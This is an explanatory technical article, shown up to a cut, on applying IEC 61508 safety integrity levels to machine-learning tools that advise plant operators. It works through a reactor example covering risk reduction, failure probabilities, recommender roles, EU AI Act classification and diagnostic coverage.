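# Safety integrity levels for machine-learning systems that advise human operators

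## What an integrity level is, and the question advisory systems raise

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent an accident. Its main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Standards for process plants, railways, machinery and road vehicles build on it. An introductory guide (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor as an example. A sensor that cuts the power before the motor's windings overheat is an instance of functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation on the windings is not, although both protect against the same hazard.

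IEC 61508 grew out of doubts about software. Before the 1980s, simple relays carried out the logic of emergency shutdown systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers questioned whether they were fit for that work. Their objections included that program logic was harder to inspect than wiring and that its faults could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered them (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). The standard allowed programmable equipment under conditions that became stricter as the danger increased. It set those conditions by safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades for how dependably a protective action must work. Machine learning raises the old objections again, more strongly. One use of it in industrial plants is the recommender, which proposes actions to a human operator but cannot carry them out. The four grades were not designed with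 recommenders in mind. A recommender's errors come from its training rather than from wear, and its output affects the plant only through a person.

### Hazard, risk and risk reduction

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a chemical reactor whose contents heat up when its cooling fails, the hazard is the reacting mixture, and the loss of cooling is the event that can cause an explosion. Suppose the reactor loses cooling an average of 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years, and every loss ends in an explosion unless someone or something intervenes.

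No plant can bring its risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how often an explosion is tolerable. Regulators, companies or society at large set that threshold, and Lundteigen notes how uncomfortable the exercise is, since any figure above zero accepts some deaths. The offshore oil and gas industry often works with 10⁻⁴ a year, once in 10,000 years, for the loss of an installation's main safety functions, such as its control room or escape ways. Individual events that could cause such a loss often face a limit ten times stricter. For the reactor, let the tolerable frequency of an explosion be 10⁻⁴ a year. Dividing the initial frequency by the tolerable one gives the risk reduction factor:

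0.1 per year ÷ 10⁻⁴ per year = 1,000

The plant therefore needs safeguards that prevent all but one in a thousand of the explosions that would otherwise happen, which is a risk reduction factor of 1,000. This factor is only as reliable as the two frequencies used to calculate it. At the stricter offshore limit, it would be 10,000.

Designers can assign the whole risk reduction to one safeguard or divide it among several. In Lundteigen's example, pressure in a tank exceeds the design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the safeguards must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safeguard that fails no more than 5 times in 10,000 demands would achieve this. So would two safeguards, one failing once in 100 demands and the other 5 times in 100, because the two probabilities multiply to the same figure. This calculation holds only if a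 fault in one safeguard does not affect the other, and it includes no margin for error in the data.

IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, so it excludes purely mechanical safeguards such as a spring-loaded relief valve. A safety function brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there, and it includes every step from the sensor to the final action. The IEC guide gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a circuit must cut the motor's power and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. A hazard analysis determines what the function must do. How dependable it must be is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or sever it, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

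### The four levels

IEC 61508 measures a function's dependability in one of two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. If demands come no more than once a year on average, the measure is the PFD, the average probability that the function fails on demand. The probability is averaged because hidden faults accumulate while a function stands idle, so failure is least likely just after a test and most likely just before the next one. If demands come more often, or if the function works continuously to keep the process safe, the measure is the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010) give an example of each. A safety valve deep in an oil well stays open until it has to close in an emergency, so it has a PFD. A car's brakes are in constant use, so they have a PFH.

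| Level | PFD (demands up to once a year) | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFD) | PFH (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

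The PFD and PFH figures in each row differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function with one demand a year and a PFD of 0.1 lets through 0.1 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is roughly where SIL 1 begins in the PFH column. The two scales therefore roughly agree at one demand a year, the frequency at which the measure changes from PFD to PFH.

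Both ends of the table matter for advisory systems. A function that fails in one or more out of ten demands gets no integrity level. At the other end, the draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest failure targets for any single system at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, on the grounds that relatively complex equipment cannot currently do better. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling depends on it because few other safeguards can help reduce the risk.

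The reactor loses cooling less than once a year, so the PFD is the right measure for a function that responds to the loss. A 1,000-fold reduction corresponds to a PFD of 10⁻³, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Read literally, the table puts that value in SIL 2, but Lundteigen takes the stricter level when a requirement lands on a border. By that rule, a single function protecting the reactor would have to meet SIL 3.

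### Random and systematic failures

Equipment can fail in two ways, and only one of them, random hardware failure, fits the bands in the table well. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification that adapts the definitions of IEC 61508 to machines, describes this as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. For example, an emergency cooling valve may corrode until it sticks. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but valves of the same type age in similar ways, so records from many of them yield a failure rate. An engineer can calculate a PFD from that rate, the interval between tests and the share of its own faults that the equipment detects.

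A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. Suppose the engineers who specified the reactor's protection considered only normal running and set a temperature limit that is too high for start-up. The protection will then fail whenever the reactor overheats during start-up without reaching that limit. Replacing the sensor with another of the same type will not help. Only a change to the design or the procedure behind the failure will remove it, and until then anyone can reproduce it by recreating the conditions that trigger it.

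A trained model with fixed weights fits this second description. Given the same inputs, it returns the same bad advice, even on a new computer. The IEC specification defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting of software only. A model that never learned to recognise a particular combination of readings has not lost that ability, because it never had it. The frequency of its errors is still meaningful, because the situations that trigger them occur with some frequency of their own, but it depends on the plant and its history as much as on the model.

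The standard sets a numerical target for random failures. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot, in general, be quantified, so it relies instead on requirements for how people specify, design, check and maintain the system. These requirements grow stricter with each level. *IEC TR 63069* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, states that software serving a function of a given SIL needs a systematic capability of the same number. Systematic capability is a grade for the control of systematic failures. The draft allows a developer who meets every requirement to claim that the function achieves its target failure measure, with systematic failures included.

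That last step is a convention based, according to the draft itself, on industry experience and judgement. It works tolerably for conventional programs because the prescribed methods have been used for decades. An integrity level therefore combines two claims, one calculated and one inferred from the quality of the work, and for a learned component it depends almost entirely on the inference.

### What can have a level

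A component has no safety integrity level (SIL) of its own, although engineers and sales brochures often refer to a "SIL 2 sensor" or a "SIL 3 controller". *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, an IEC explanatory text reproduced by the automation manufacturer Omron, explains that such a label means the component can support safety functions up to that level. This capability alone does not bring a function to the level. Omron's companion text, *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, applies the same rule to programs, which have no SIL in isolation from the system around them.

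Under the scope of the draft third edition, users may apply the standard to part of a safety function, such as a component or a tool, but the standard provides no final SIL statement for that part. The 2010 edition is still in force. Voting on the final text of the new first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

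The rule is practical because one can tell little from a component's PFD without knowing how the components are arranged. Abrahamsen and Røed give the example of a subsea oil well, where industry guidance requires SIL 3 for the function that seals the well in an emergency. One component, an electrical relay, has a PFD of 1.18 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The function as a whole still has a PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, within SIL 3, because several valves offer alternative ways of sealing the well. When components form a single chain, any one failure defeats the function, so small failure probabilities roughly add up and the function's PFD is higher than that of its worst component.

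Abrahamsen and Røed do not think a function's calculated PFD is enough to determine its SIL. Their calculation assumes subcontractors with long experience of Norwegian waters, but in their example the subcontractor is new to the area and the crew has never carried out some of the operations. They therefore think a reviewer might deny the function SIL 3 even though its PFD is within the band.

The safety function a recommender might serve runs from the reactor's sensors through the model, the display and the operator to the valve. Under this rule, a supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 recommender" can at most mean that the software could support a SIL 2 function if every other part, including the operator, were good enough.

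### The reactor with a recommender

The reactor in this example has an emergency cooling valve that the operator can open from the control room. A recommender reads the plant's instruments and displays advice to open the valve when the cooling fails. The operator decides whether to follow it. The plant may also have a trip, an automatic safety function that shuts the process down without the operator. If present, the trip has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band and reduces the risk 200-fold.

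With only the trip in place, explosions would occur 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 2,000 years, which is five times the tolerable frequency. The recommender and the operator together must reduce this frequency by a factor of five, so they can fail to open the valve in up to one in five losses of cooling. A failure probability of 0.2 is too high to qualify for SIL 1, the lowest level in the standard, so the advice does not have to meet that level.

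Without the trip, the same advice has to provide the full risk reduction factor of 1,000. The chain from sensor to valve may then fail only once in a thousand losses of cooling, which is a SIL 3 requirement on the cautious reading of the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. This requirement is 200 times stricter, although the model, the screen and the operator are the same. The plant's own experience could not come close to confirming that the chain meets it, because at one loss of cooling every ten years, a thousand losses would take 10,000 years.

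The question is whether a risk analysis can credit the recommender and the operator with reducing risk by a factor of five alongside the trip, and whether any evidence could justify crediting them with a factor of 1,000 without it. The calculation for the first case assumes that the trip is independent of the advice. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, one false reading could disable the trip and mislead the recommender, and the two failure probabilities could no longer simply be multiplied. The figures also cover only the response to a loss of cooling. Bad advice during normal running, such as a recommendation to shut off a working cooling pump, could itself start a dangerous event, and the 0.1 a year does not include such events.

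## When advice to an operator counts as part of a safety function

IEC documents do not support treating a recommender as an aid outside functional safety just because the operator is free to ignore it. A plant that treats it this way might never consider integrity levels.

### Advice within the scope of IEC 61508

IEC's 2004 guide lists examples of systems that the standard covers, including emergency shutdown, railway signalling and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". It also lists much older devices that work by informing people, such as a crane's safe load indicator, which warns the driver of an excessive load, and a car's indicator lights, which warn other road users of a turn. Omron's *Can I See Some Practical Examples For IEC 61508?*, which reproduces IEC's answer to a common question, has a similar list that also includes the decision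 support tool.

The definitions also support treating the operator as part of a safety-related system. The guide includes "any critical actions of a human operator" in such a system. The final draft of the first edition's definitions, IEC (1997), describes a person who receives information from a programmable device and performs a safety action based on it, which is almost exactly a recommender's situation. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, quotes a note in the 2010 edition that a person can form part of a safety-related system. The IEC draft of the third edition keeps the note.

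The "only recommends" view has some support. A list in an introductory guide is not a requirement, and IEC reissued the guide in 2005 as a technical report, not a standard. According to the note about people, the standard includes the operator in the system but does not consider human factors in detail, so it gives little help with assessing the operator. A plant cannot avoid the standard by not designating its recommender, even though the 1997 definition covers only a "designated" system, because the guide treats any system that carries out a safety function as safety-related. A recommender is outside the standard if the risk analysis does not count on its advice to reduce risk and bad advice could not increase the risk, but neither condition follows from the fact that it only recommends.

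The draft third edition excludes an electronic system from the standard's scope if the system can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. With the trip in place, the reactor's advice is allowed to fail in one loss of cooling in five, which is below SIL 1. But on its own the advice would only reduce explosions from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, which is still 200 times the tolerable rate, so it stays within scope even though it has no level to meet. The analyst must at least write the claim down, since the final draft of the first edition's general requirements, IEC (1997), requires the hazard analysis to detail any credit for human intervention.

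### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to recommend a needed action, for example if the reactor's recommender displays nothing when the cooling fails. A commission error is a recommendation to take a harmful action, such as shutting off a working cooling pump.

Fowler draws a similar distinction for safety functions in general. A function that fails to operate removes some of the plant's risk reduction but adds no new risk, whereas one that operates wrongly adds a risk that would not exist without it. Omissions therefore cannot make the plant more dangerous than it would be without the recommender. If the recommender missed every loss of cooling, the reactor with its trip would explode 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, the same rate as with no recommender. Commission errors can raise the rate above that. If the operator followed one harmful recommendation a year and lost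 the cooling each time, those events alone would cause 5 × 10⁻³ explosions a year, ten times the rate without the recommender.

A function can also work as designed and still not reduce risk enough. Suppose one loss of cooling in a hundred develops too fast for any operator to respond. Even perfect advice to a perfect operator then reduces the risk by a factor of 100 at most, but without its trip the reactor needs a factor of 1,000. Fowler therefore wants engineers to work out first what a function could achieve if it never failed, and then set targets for its failures.

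On one reading, the target probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers all the ways a function can fail, including wrong operation. This is difficult to apply to a recommender, because it can give harmful advice during normal running, when there is no demand. The analyst has to add such advice separately, as a frequency.

### Three roles for a recommender

How much these errors matter depends on what the operator uses the recommender for and what else would prompt the operator to act. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, defines a scale of usage levels, but distinguishing three roles is enough to settle most questions of scope.

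The recommender's role is most demanding when it is the operator's only prompt to act. For example, a control room may have no alarm for a loss of cooling, so the operator opens the emergency valve only when the recommender advises it. The recommender is then part of the safety function, like the sensor and the valve, and the function fails whenever the recommender omits the advice. The failures permitted for the whole function must also be divided among the sensor, the recommender, the operator and the valve.

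A plant may instead add the recommender to a conventional alarm, which sounds when the coolant flow drops below a fixed limit. If the analyst credits only the alarm and the operator's response to it, the credited function still works when the recommender fails to give advice, as long as operators keep responding to the alarm itself. But after months in which good advice has accompanied every genuine alarm, a crew may start to wait for the advice and dismiss an alarm that comes without it. The crew then acts only when the recommender prompts it, even though no drawing or procedure has changed. Wrong advice can also lead operators to dismiss the alarm more directly, for example a message that the flow sensor is probably faulty.

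An analyst who wants to leave such a recommender without a safety integrity level therefore needs evidence of how the crew behaves with it, as well as a diagram showing a separate alarm. If the analyst claims that operators respond better because of the recommender, it becomes part of the safety function again.

A production optimiser advises on feed rates, temperatures and coolant flow to raise output or save energy. It has no part in emergencies and reduces no risk, so its omissions cost money at most. Its errors of commission can cause a loss of cooling, and each such loss places an extra demand on the trip.

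### The limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

The rules for ordinary process control fit the production optimiser best. IEC 61508 separates the hazardous equipment from the system that controls it and from the safeguards. In the 1997 definitions, a control system responds to signals from the process or an operator and generates outputs that make the equipment run as desired. An optimiser sends its output to a person, so the optimiser belongs to the control system only if the operator does too. Fowler reads the term broadly enough to include the operator, as one of his examples is a road vehicle's control system together with its driver.

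Control systems cause some of the demands that safeguards must handle, but few plants would want to develop all their process control to an integrity level. The standard's first part lets them leave a control system undesignated, meaning that it does not count as safety-related, on four conditions:

- The engineers support the dangerous failure rate that they claim for it with operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database of generic equipment.
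- The rate that they claim is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- They identify every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure mode and allow for it in the safety requirements.
- They keep the control system separate and independent from the safeguards.

These conditions come from the 1997 text and match the summary in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*. In the 2010 edition, as Fowler quotes it, the numerical limit applies to each single function of the control system.

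The limit restricts the failure rate that engineers may claim for the control system, which may in fact fail far less often. SIL 1 begins at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a lower figure would claim the benefit of an integrity level without the work required to achieve it. Engineers who want to claim 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour must designate the control system as safety-related and meet the requirements for SIL 1.

Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the limit comes to 0.088 dangerous failures, or one in about 11 years. For the reactor this is a lot. Suppose its production optimiser stays undesignated and the engineers claim the lowest rate allowed, counting as a dangerous failure any harmful recommendation that the operator follows and that leads to a loss of cooling. These losses come on top of the 0.1 a year from other causes. In those other cases, the emergency advice and the operator together still fail one time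 in five. Where the operator has just caused the loss by following bad advice, it would be rash to count on the same operator to put it right, so only the trip counts. The losses that the trip alone must handle are then:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.088 = 0.108 per year

To keep explosions at 10⁻⁴ a year, the trip needs a PFD of about 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻³, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The plant could avoid the stricter requirement by grading the optimiser, or by having an independent device enforce a minimum coolant flow whatever the operator enters.

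The condition on data may be harder to meet than the limit itself. A database of generic equipment is unlikely to cover a model trained on one plant's history, so the failure rate would have to come from operating experience or a reliability analysis. If these support only a higher rate, the engineers must use it, and the trip must be even more reliable to compensate.

### Alarm filters, bypass advice and test intervals

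When a tool doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles, it helps to identify which figure in the risk analysis would change if its advice were wrong.

A tool that ranks or hides alarms to spare operators the irrelevant ones does not recommend any action. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, list the prediction of chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, among the possible uses of AI in the chemical industry. Suppose the reactor's risk analysis credits an operator who responds to a conventional cooling alarm and fails one time in five. If the tool hides that alarm in one of every ten losses of cooling, the operator responds in only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. The failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and the frequency of explosions from 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The tool is therefore part of the safety function,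 even though the analysis gives it no credit. Ranking is safer than hiding only if the operator reliably reads far enough down the list to see the alarm. The simplest remedy is to give every credited alarm a fixed place on the panel that the tool cannot alter.

A tool that advises bypassing a trip affects the trip's PFD. Engineers bypass a trip (temporarily disable it) for purposes such as testing. If mistaken advice keeps the reactor's trip out of service for 44 hours a year, or 0.5% of the time, the trip's PFD doubles to about 0.01. This figure assumes that bypasses happen at random times, but they may not. A model that has learned that high temperature readings are usually false may advise a bypass just when a real loss of cooling produces one, and then a bypass of a few minutes is enough to stop the trip from working when it is needed. The plant cannot treat such a tool as an undesignated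 control system, because the tool is not independent of the safeguard it advises on. The plant must either grade the tool or add a barrier behind it, such as a key that a second person holds and a timer that restores the trip.

Advice on test intervals can weaken a safety function, even though the maintenance planner who receives it may have weeks to consider it. Hidden faults last longer when tests are less frequent, so a trip's average PFD grows roughly in proportion to the interval. Tripling the interval would raise the average PFD of the reactor's trip from 5 × 10⁻³ to 1.5 × 10⁻², which would lower the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1 and increase the frequency of explosions from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

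A tool that gives the same bad advice for every trip on the site weakens all of them at once. In Lundteigen's tank example, the two safeguards together let through 5 demands in 10,000. If each safeguard's failure probability triples, they let through 45. Even that figure is doubtful, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Under the 1997 IEC text, engineers may treat safeguards as independent only if, among other conditions, they share no operational, maintenance or test procedures, or if an analysis shows that they are independent enough. A single model that sets every test interval is arguably a shared test procedure. No alarm would reveal its error, which would be found only in later tests or in an accident.

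### European law on safety components

European law uses a different test. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, a classification that depends partly on the definition of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote that definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Neither criterion depends on whether the output goes to a machine or a person. A recommender that advises on a loss of cooling meets the first, whether it is the operator's only prompt or supplements an alarm.

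The production optimiser is harder to classify. The amended Act excludes AI systems that serve solely "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation and similar purposes, but the next paragraph includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new definition as narrower but notes this exception. The wording leaves unclear whether the exception applies when a trip would catch the optimiser's bad advice. A supplier could argue that nobody is in danger while the trip works, and a regulator could answer that a failure is already dangerous if it needs a trip. IEC 61508 addresses a similar question by setting a failure rate and requiring independence, but the Act's definition contains neither.

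Another difference between the tests is that under the Act the provider determines a system's intended purpose, whereas under IEC 61508 the risk analysis for the particular plant determines what a safety function relies on. If a supplier sells a tool as an optimiser but a plant uses it as its only cooling alarm, the tool might not meet the Act's test of purpose, though the test of whether its failure endangers people would still apply.

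A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment, or if it serves one of the uses in a separate list. The original proposal, as Sovrano and Masetti quote it, listed safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the adopted Act keeps them. The list does not include chemical production, so the same recommender could be high-risk in a power station but not in a chemical plant, unless it came as part of a regulated product.

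None of the high-risk obligations applies yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products. A type of system that is already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a learned system's exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as such a change.

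The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The 2026 amendments exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, but they require the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Which systems these requirements cover still depends on the AI Act's classification. EUROGIP's examples are an autonomous anti-collision device, a vision system that detects people and a control system for a safety component, and it does not describe any of them as advising an operator. The definition does not exclude advice, however, so a tool that advises a crane driver on safe loads could fall within it. The reactor's recommender is probably outside the Machinery Regulation, because a reactor vessel is not ordinarily a machine.

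## How failure rates and diagnostic coverage yield an integrity level

The reactor's trip is a chain of three parts: a temperature transmitter, a controller that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that stops the feed. Engineers calculate each part's contribution to the PFD from how often it fails, the fraction of its faults that automatic checks reveal, and how often someone tests it. The contributions add up to the trip's PFD of 5 × 10⁻³. IEC 61508 also caps the level that a given arrangement of hardware can achieve, however low its PFD, so the PFD alone does not determine the trip's level.

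### Safe, detected and undetected failures

A transmitter failure can be safe or dangerous. If the reading jumps to the top of the scale, the controller shuts the reactor down unnecessarily. This failure is safe because it leaves the plant in a safe state, although it interrupts production. If the reading freezes at a normal value, the failure is dangerous because the trip will not respond when the reactor overheats. The classification depends on how the plant uses the device. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous if the safety action is to close it but safe if the action is to open it.

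Dangerous failures also differ in how long they stay hidden. Automatic self-tests detect some of them almost at once, and technicians can often repair these within hours. The others stay hidden until the next periodic test, or until the cooling fails and the trip does nothing. A device's total failure rate λ therefore has three parts:

λ = λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the detected share of the dangerous failure rate:

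DC = λ_DD ÷ (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Diagnostic coverage excludes faults that only a periodic test reveals, according to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*. IEC's machinery specification adds that the definition holds only for components with constant failure rates.

To find the three rates, engineers list how each component of a device can fail, how often each failure occurs, whether its effect is safe or dangerous, and which self-test, if any, would reveal it. Rausand divides the self-tests into two kinds. Reference diagnostics check a single circuit against known characteristics such as voltage, temperature or signal timing. Comparison diagnostics compare data from two or more units that should agree.

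Suppose the reactor's transmitter has a dangerous failure rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 100 years. It reports the temperature as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a current of zero reveals a broken wire. If checks of this kind detect 60% of the dangerous failures, the rate of undetected ones, λ_DU, is 40% of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.56 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. These checks would miss a reading frozen in the middle of the range, but a comparison with another transmitter could expose it. If adding that comparison raises the coverage to 90%, λ_DU falls to 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

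Designers can also turn dangerous failures into safe ones. In Lundteigen's example, a relay needs power to start the safety action, so a power cut prevents the action. If the designer instead uses power to hold the action back, a power cut starts it.

### From a failure rate to a PFD

Suppose technicians test the transmitter every τ hours and repair whatever they find. Straight after a test, the probability that it has a hidden dangerous fault is zero. With a constant failure rate, the probability t hours later is 1 − e^(−λ_DU·t), which is very close to λ_DU·t as long as the product is well below 0.1. The PFD is the average of this probability over the whole interval:

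PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ_DU·t dt = λ_DU·τ/2

The factor of one half appears because a fault is equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

With a yearly test, τ is 8,760 hours. At 60% coverage, the transmitter's PFD is:

4.56 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 2 × 10⁻³

The probability of a hidden fault rises from zero just after the test to about 4 × 10⁻³ just before the next. The PFD would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 90% coverage and about 5 × 10⁻³ with no self-tests. IEC presents this type of calculation as an example technique in its guidance on applying the standard, so analysts may use others.

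The trip fails if any of its three parts fails, so their PFDs add up. Let the controller and the valve together contribute 3 × 10⁻³:

2 × 10⁻³ + 3 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻³

This is the trip's PFD, and it falls in the band for SIL 2. Better self-tests in the transmitter would not bring the trip to SIL 3. At 90% coverage the trip's PFD falls to 3.5 × 10⁻³, and even a transmitter that never failed would leave it at 3 × 10⁻³. More frequent tests help more, because they lower the PFD of all three parts. If technicians tested the whole trip every two months instead of every year, its PFD would fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁴, in the band for SIL 3. Lundteigen cautions that frequent testing only compensates for the equipment's failures and does not make it more reliable.

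Duplicating a part has a much larger calculated effect. If either of two transmitters can start the shutdown, the temperature measurement fails only when both have hidden faults at the same time. The PFD of the pair is (λ_DU·τ)²/3, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 400 times lower than for one transmitter. The formula applies only if the two fail independently, but in practice a shared cause, such as the same calibration mistake on both, is likely to matter more than two separate faults.

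If demands are frequent enough to require a PFH instead, a single channel's PFH is roughly λ_DU. The reactor's transmitter would then have a PFH of 4.56 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in the SIL 2 band for PFH. The test interval is no longer in the formula because testing no longer reduces the figure. Lundteigen allows analysts to leave detected failures out of the PFH only if detection forces the process into its safe state, since the next demand may come before the repair.

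### How far the assumptions hold

The PFD formula assumes that repairs are quick, that every test finds every fault and that the failure rate is constant. The assumption about repairs usually causes little error. If technicians restore the transmitter within eight hours of a detected failure, these failures add 6.84 × 10⁻⁷ × 8 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ to its PFD, less than 0.3% of the total. Lundteigen makes an exception for subsea equipment, which can take weeks or months to retrieve. If the reactor kept running for three months with a faulty transmitter while the plant waited for a spare, detected failures would add 1.5 × 10⁻³, raising the transmitter's PFD to 3.5 × 10⁻³.

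Imperfect tests are a bigger problem. For example, technicians can close shutdown valves one at a time but may have no way to simulate a shutdown of the whole plant, in which every valve draws on the same hydraulic supply at once. Lundteigen gives examples of tests that find 85% to 95% of the hidden faults and leave the rest until a complete test or a replacement. Suppose the yearly test of the reactor's transmitter finds 90% of the hidden faults, and the plant replaces the transmitter every ten years. The faults that the test can find contribute 1.8 × 10⁻³ to the PFD. The other 10% can stay hidden for up to ten years and contribute 2 × 10⁻³, more than the first 90%. The trip's PFD becomes 6.8 × 10⁻³. The trip is still in the SIL 2 band, but even with the recommender and the operator working as planned, the frequency of explosions rises from 10⁻⁴ to almost 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

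Lundteigen considers a constant failure rate a reasonable assumption for electronics, but mechanical parts such as valves fail more often as they wear out. For these parts, analysts treat the rate as constant over a short period and recalculate it from the plant's own records.

The choice of data can matter more than any of these assumptions. Lundteigen compares two sources for the rate of undetected dangerous failures in pressure transmitters. The manufacturer of one widely used model gives between 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A Norwegian handbook based on operating experience in the petroleum industry gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for pressure transmitters in general, which is 48 to 63 times higher. If a transmitter like this started the reactor's trip, with the same controller and valve, the trip's PFD would be 3.2 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) using the manufacturer's higher figure and 1.2 × 10⁻² (SIL 1)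 using the handbook's.

Part of the gap arises because the sources count different failures. Manufacturers leave out systematic failures because they cannot foresee how customers will install and use their products, while field records include many of these failures. A maintenance crew often has no time to find the cause, so it repairs the device without removing the fault, and the failure recurs at irregular times, much like a random one. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute more than random ones to the failure rates seen in operation, and would exclude them from the statistics only where engineers can show that they have completely removed the cause. The standard's definitions therefore separate random failures, which are calculated, from systematic ones, which are not, more clearly than engineers can in practice.

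Abrahamsen and Røed propose that analysts hold a workshop to rate the uncertainty of each assumption in such calculations as low, medium or high before anyone draws a conclusion about the level. The uncertainty is high if the assumption greatly simplifies reality, reliable data are lacking or experts disagree, but an assumption that hardly affects the PFD can get a lower rating. The transmitter's failure rate would probably deserve a high rating, since the choice of source alone can move the trip from one level to another.

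### Limits on the arrangement of hardware

As a cruder defence against optimistic failure rates, IEC 61508 limits the integrity level that each part of a safety function can support, based on the part's complexity and the number of faults it can tolerate. Lundteigen explains these architectural constraints as a way to limit trust in PFD calculations, because an underestimated failure rate can make an overly simple design look good enough.

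The standard offers two ways to apply them. Route 1H uses the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) ÷ (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

It also divides devices into two types. For a type A device, engineers know all the failure modes, can predict how the device behaves when it fails and have sufficient failure data. A device that doesn't meet all three conditions is type B. Valves and switches without programmed logic are generally type A. Controllers and sensors with built-in processors are usually type B, partly because nobody can be certain of having found every way their software may fail.

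Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a part of the function can have and still work. A single transmitter has a tolerance of zero. A group that needs k of its n channels to work has a tolerance of n − k, according to a course text from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Three transmitters therefore tolerate one fault if any two are enough. The table gives the highest level that a part can support under Route 1H.

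| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no fault tolerated | Type A, one fault tolerated | Type B, no fault tolerated | Type B, one fault tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Tolerating two faults raises the limit by one more level, up to SIL 4.

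To look up the reactor's transmitter, suppose that its rate of safe failures is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 60% diagnostic coverage, its safe failure fraction is:

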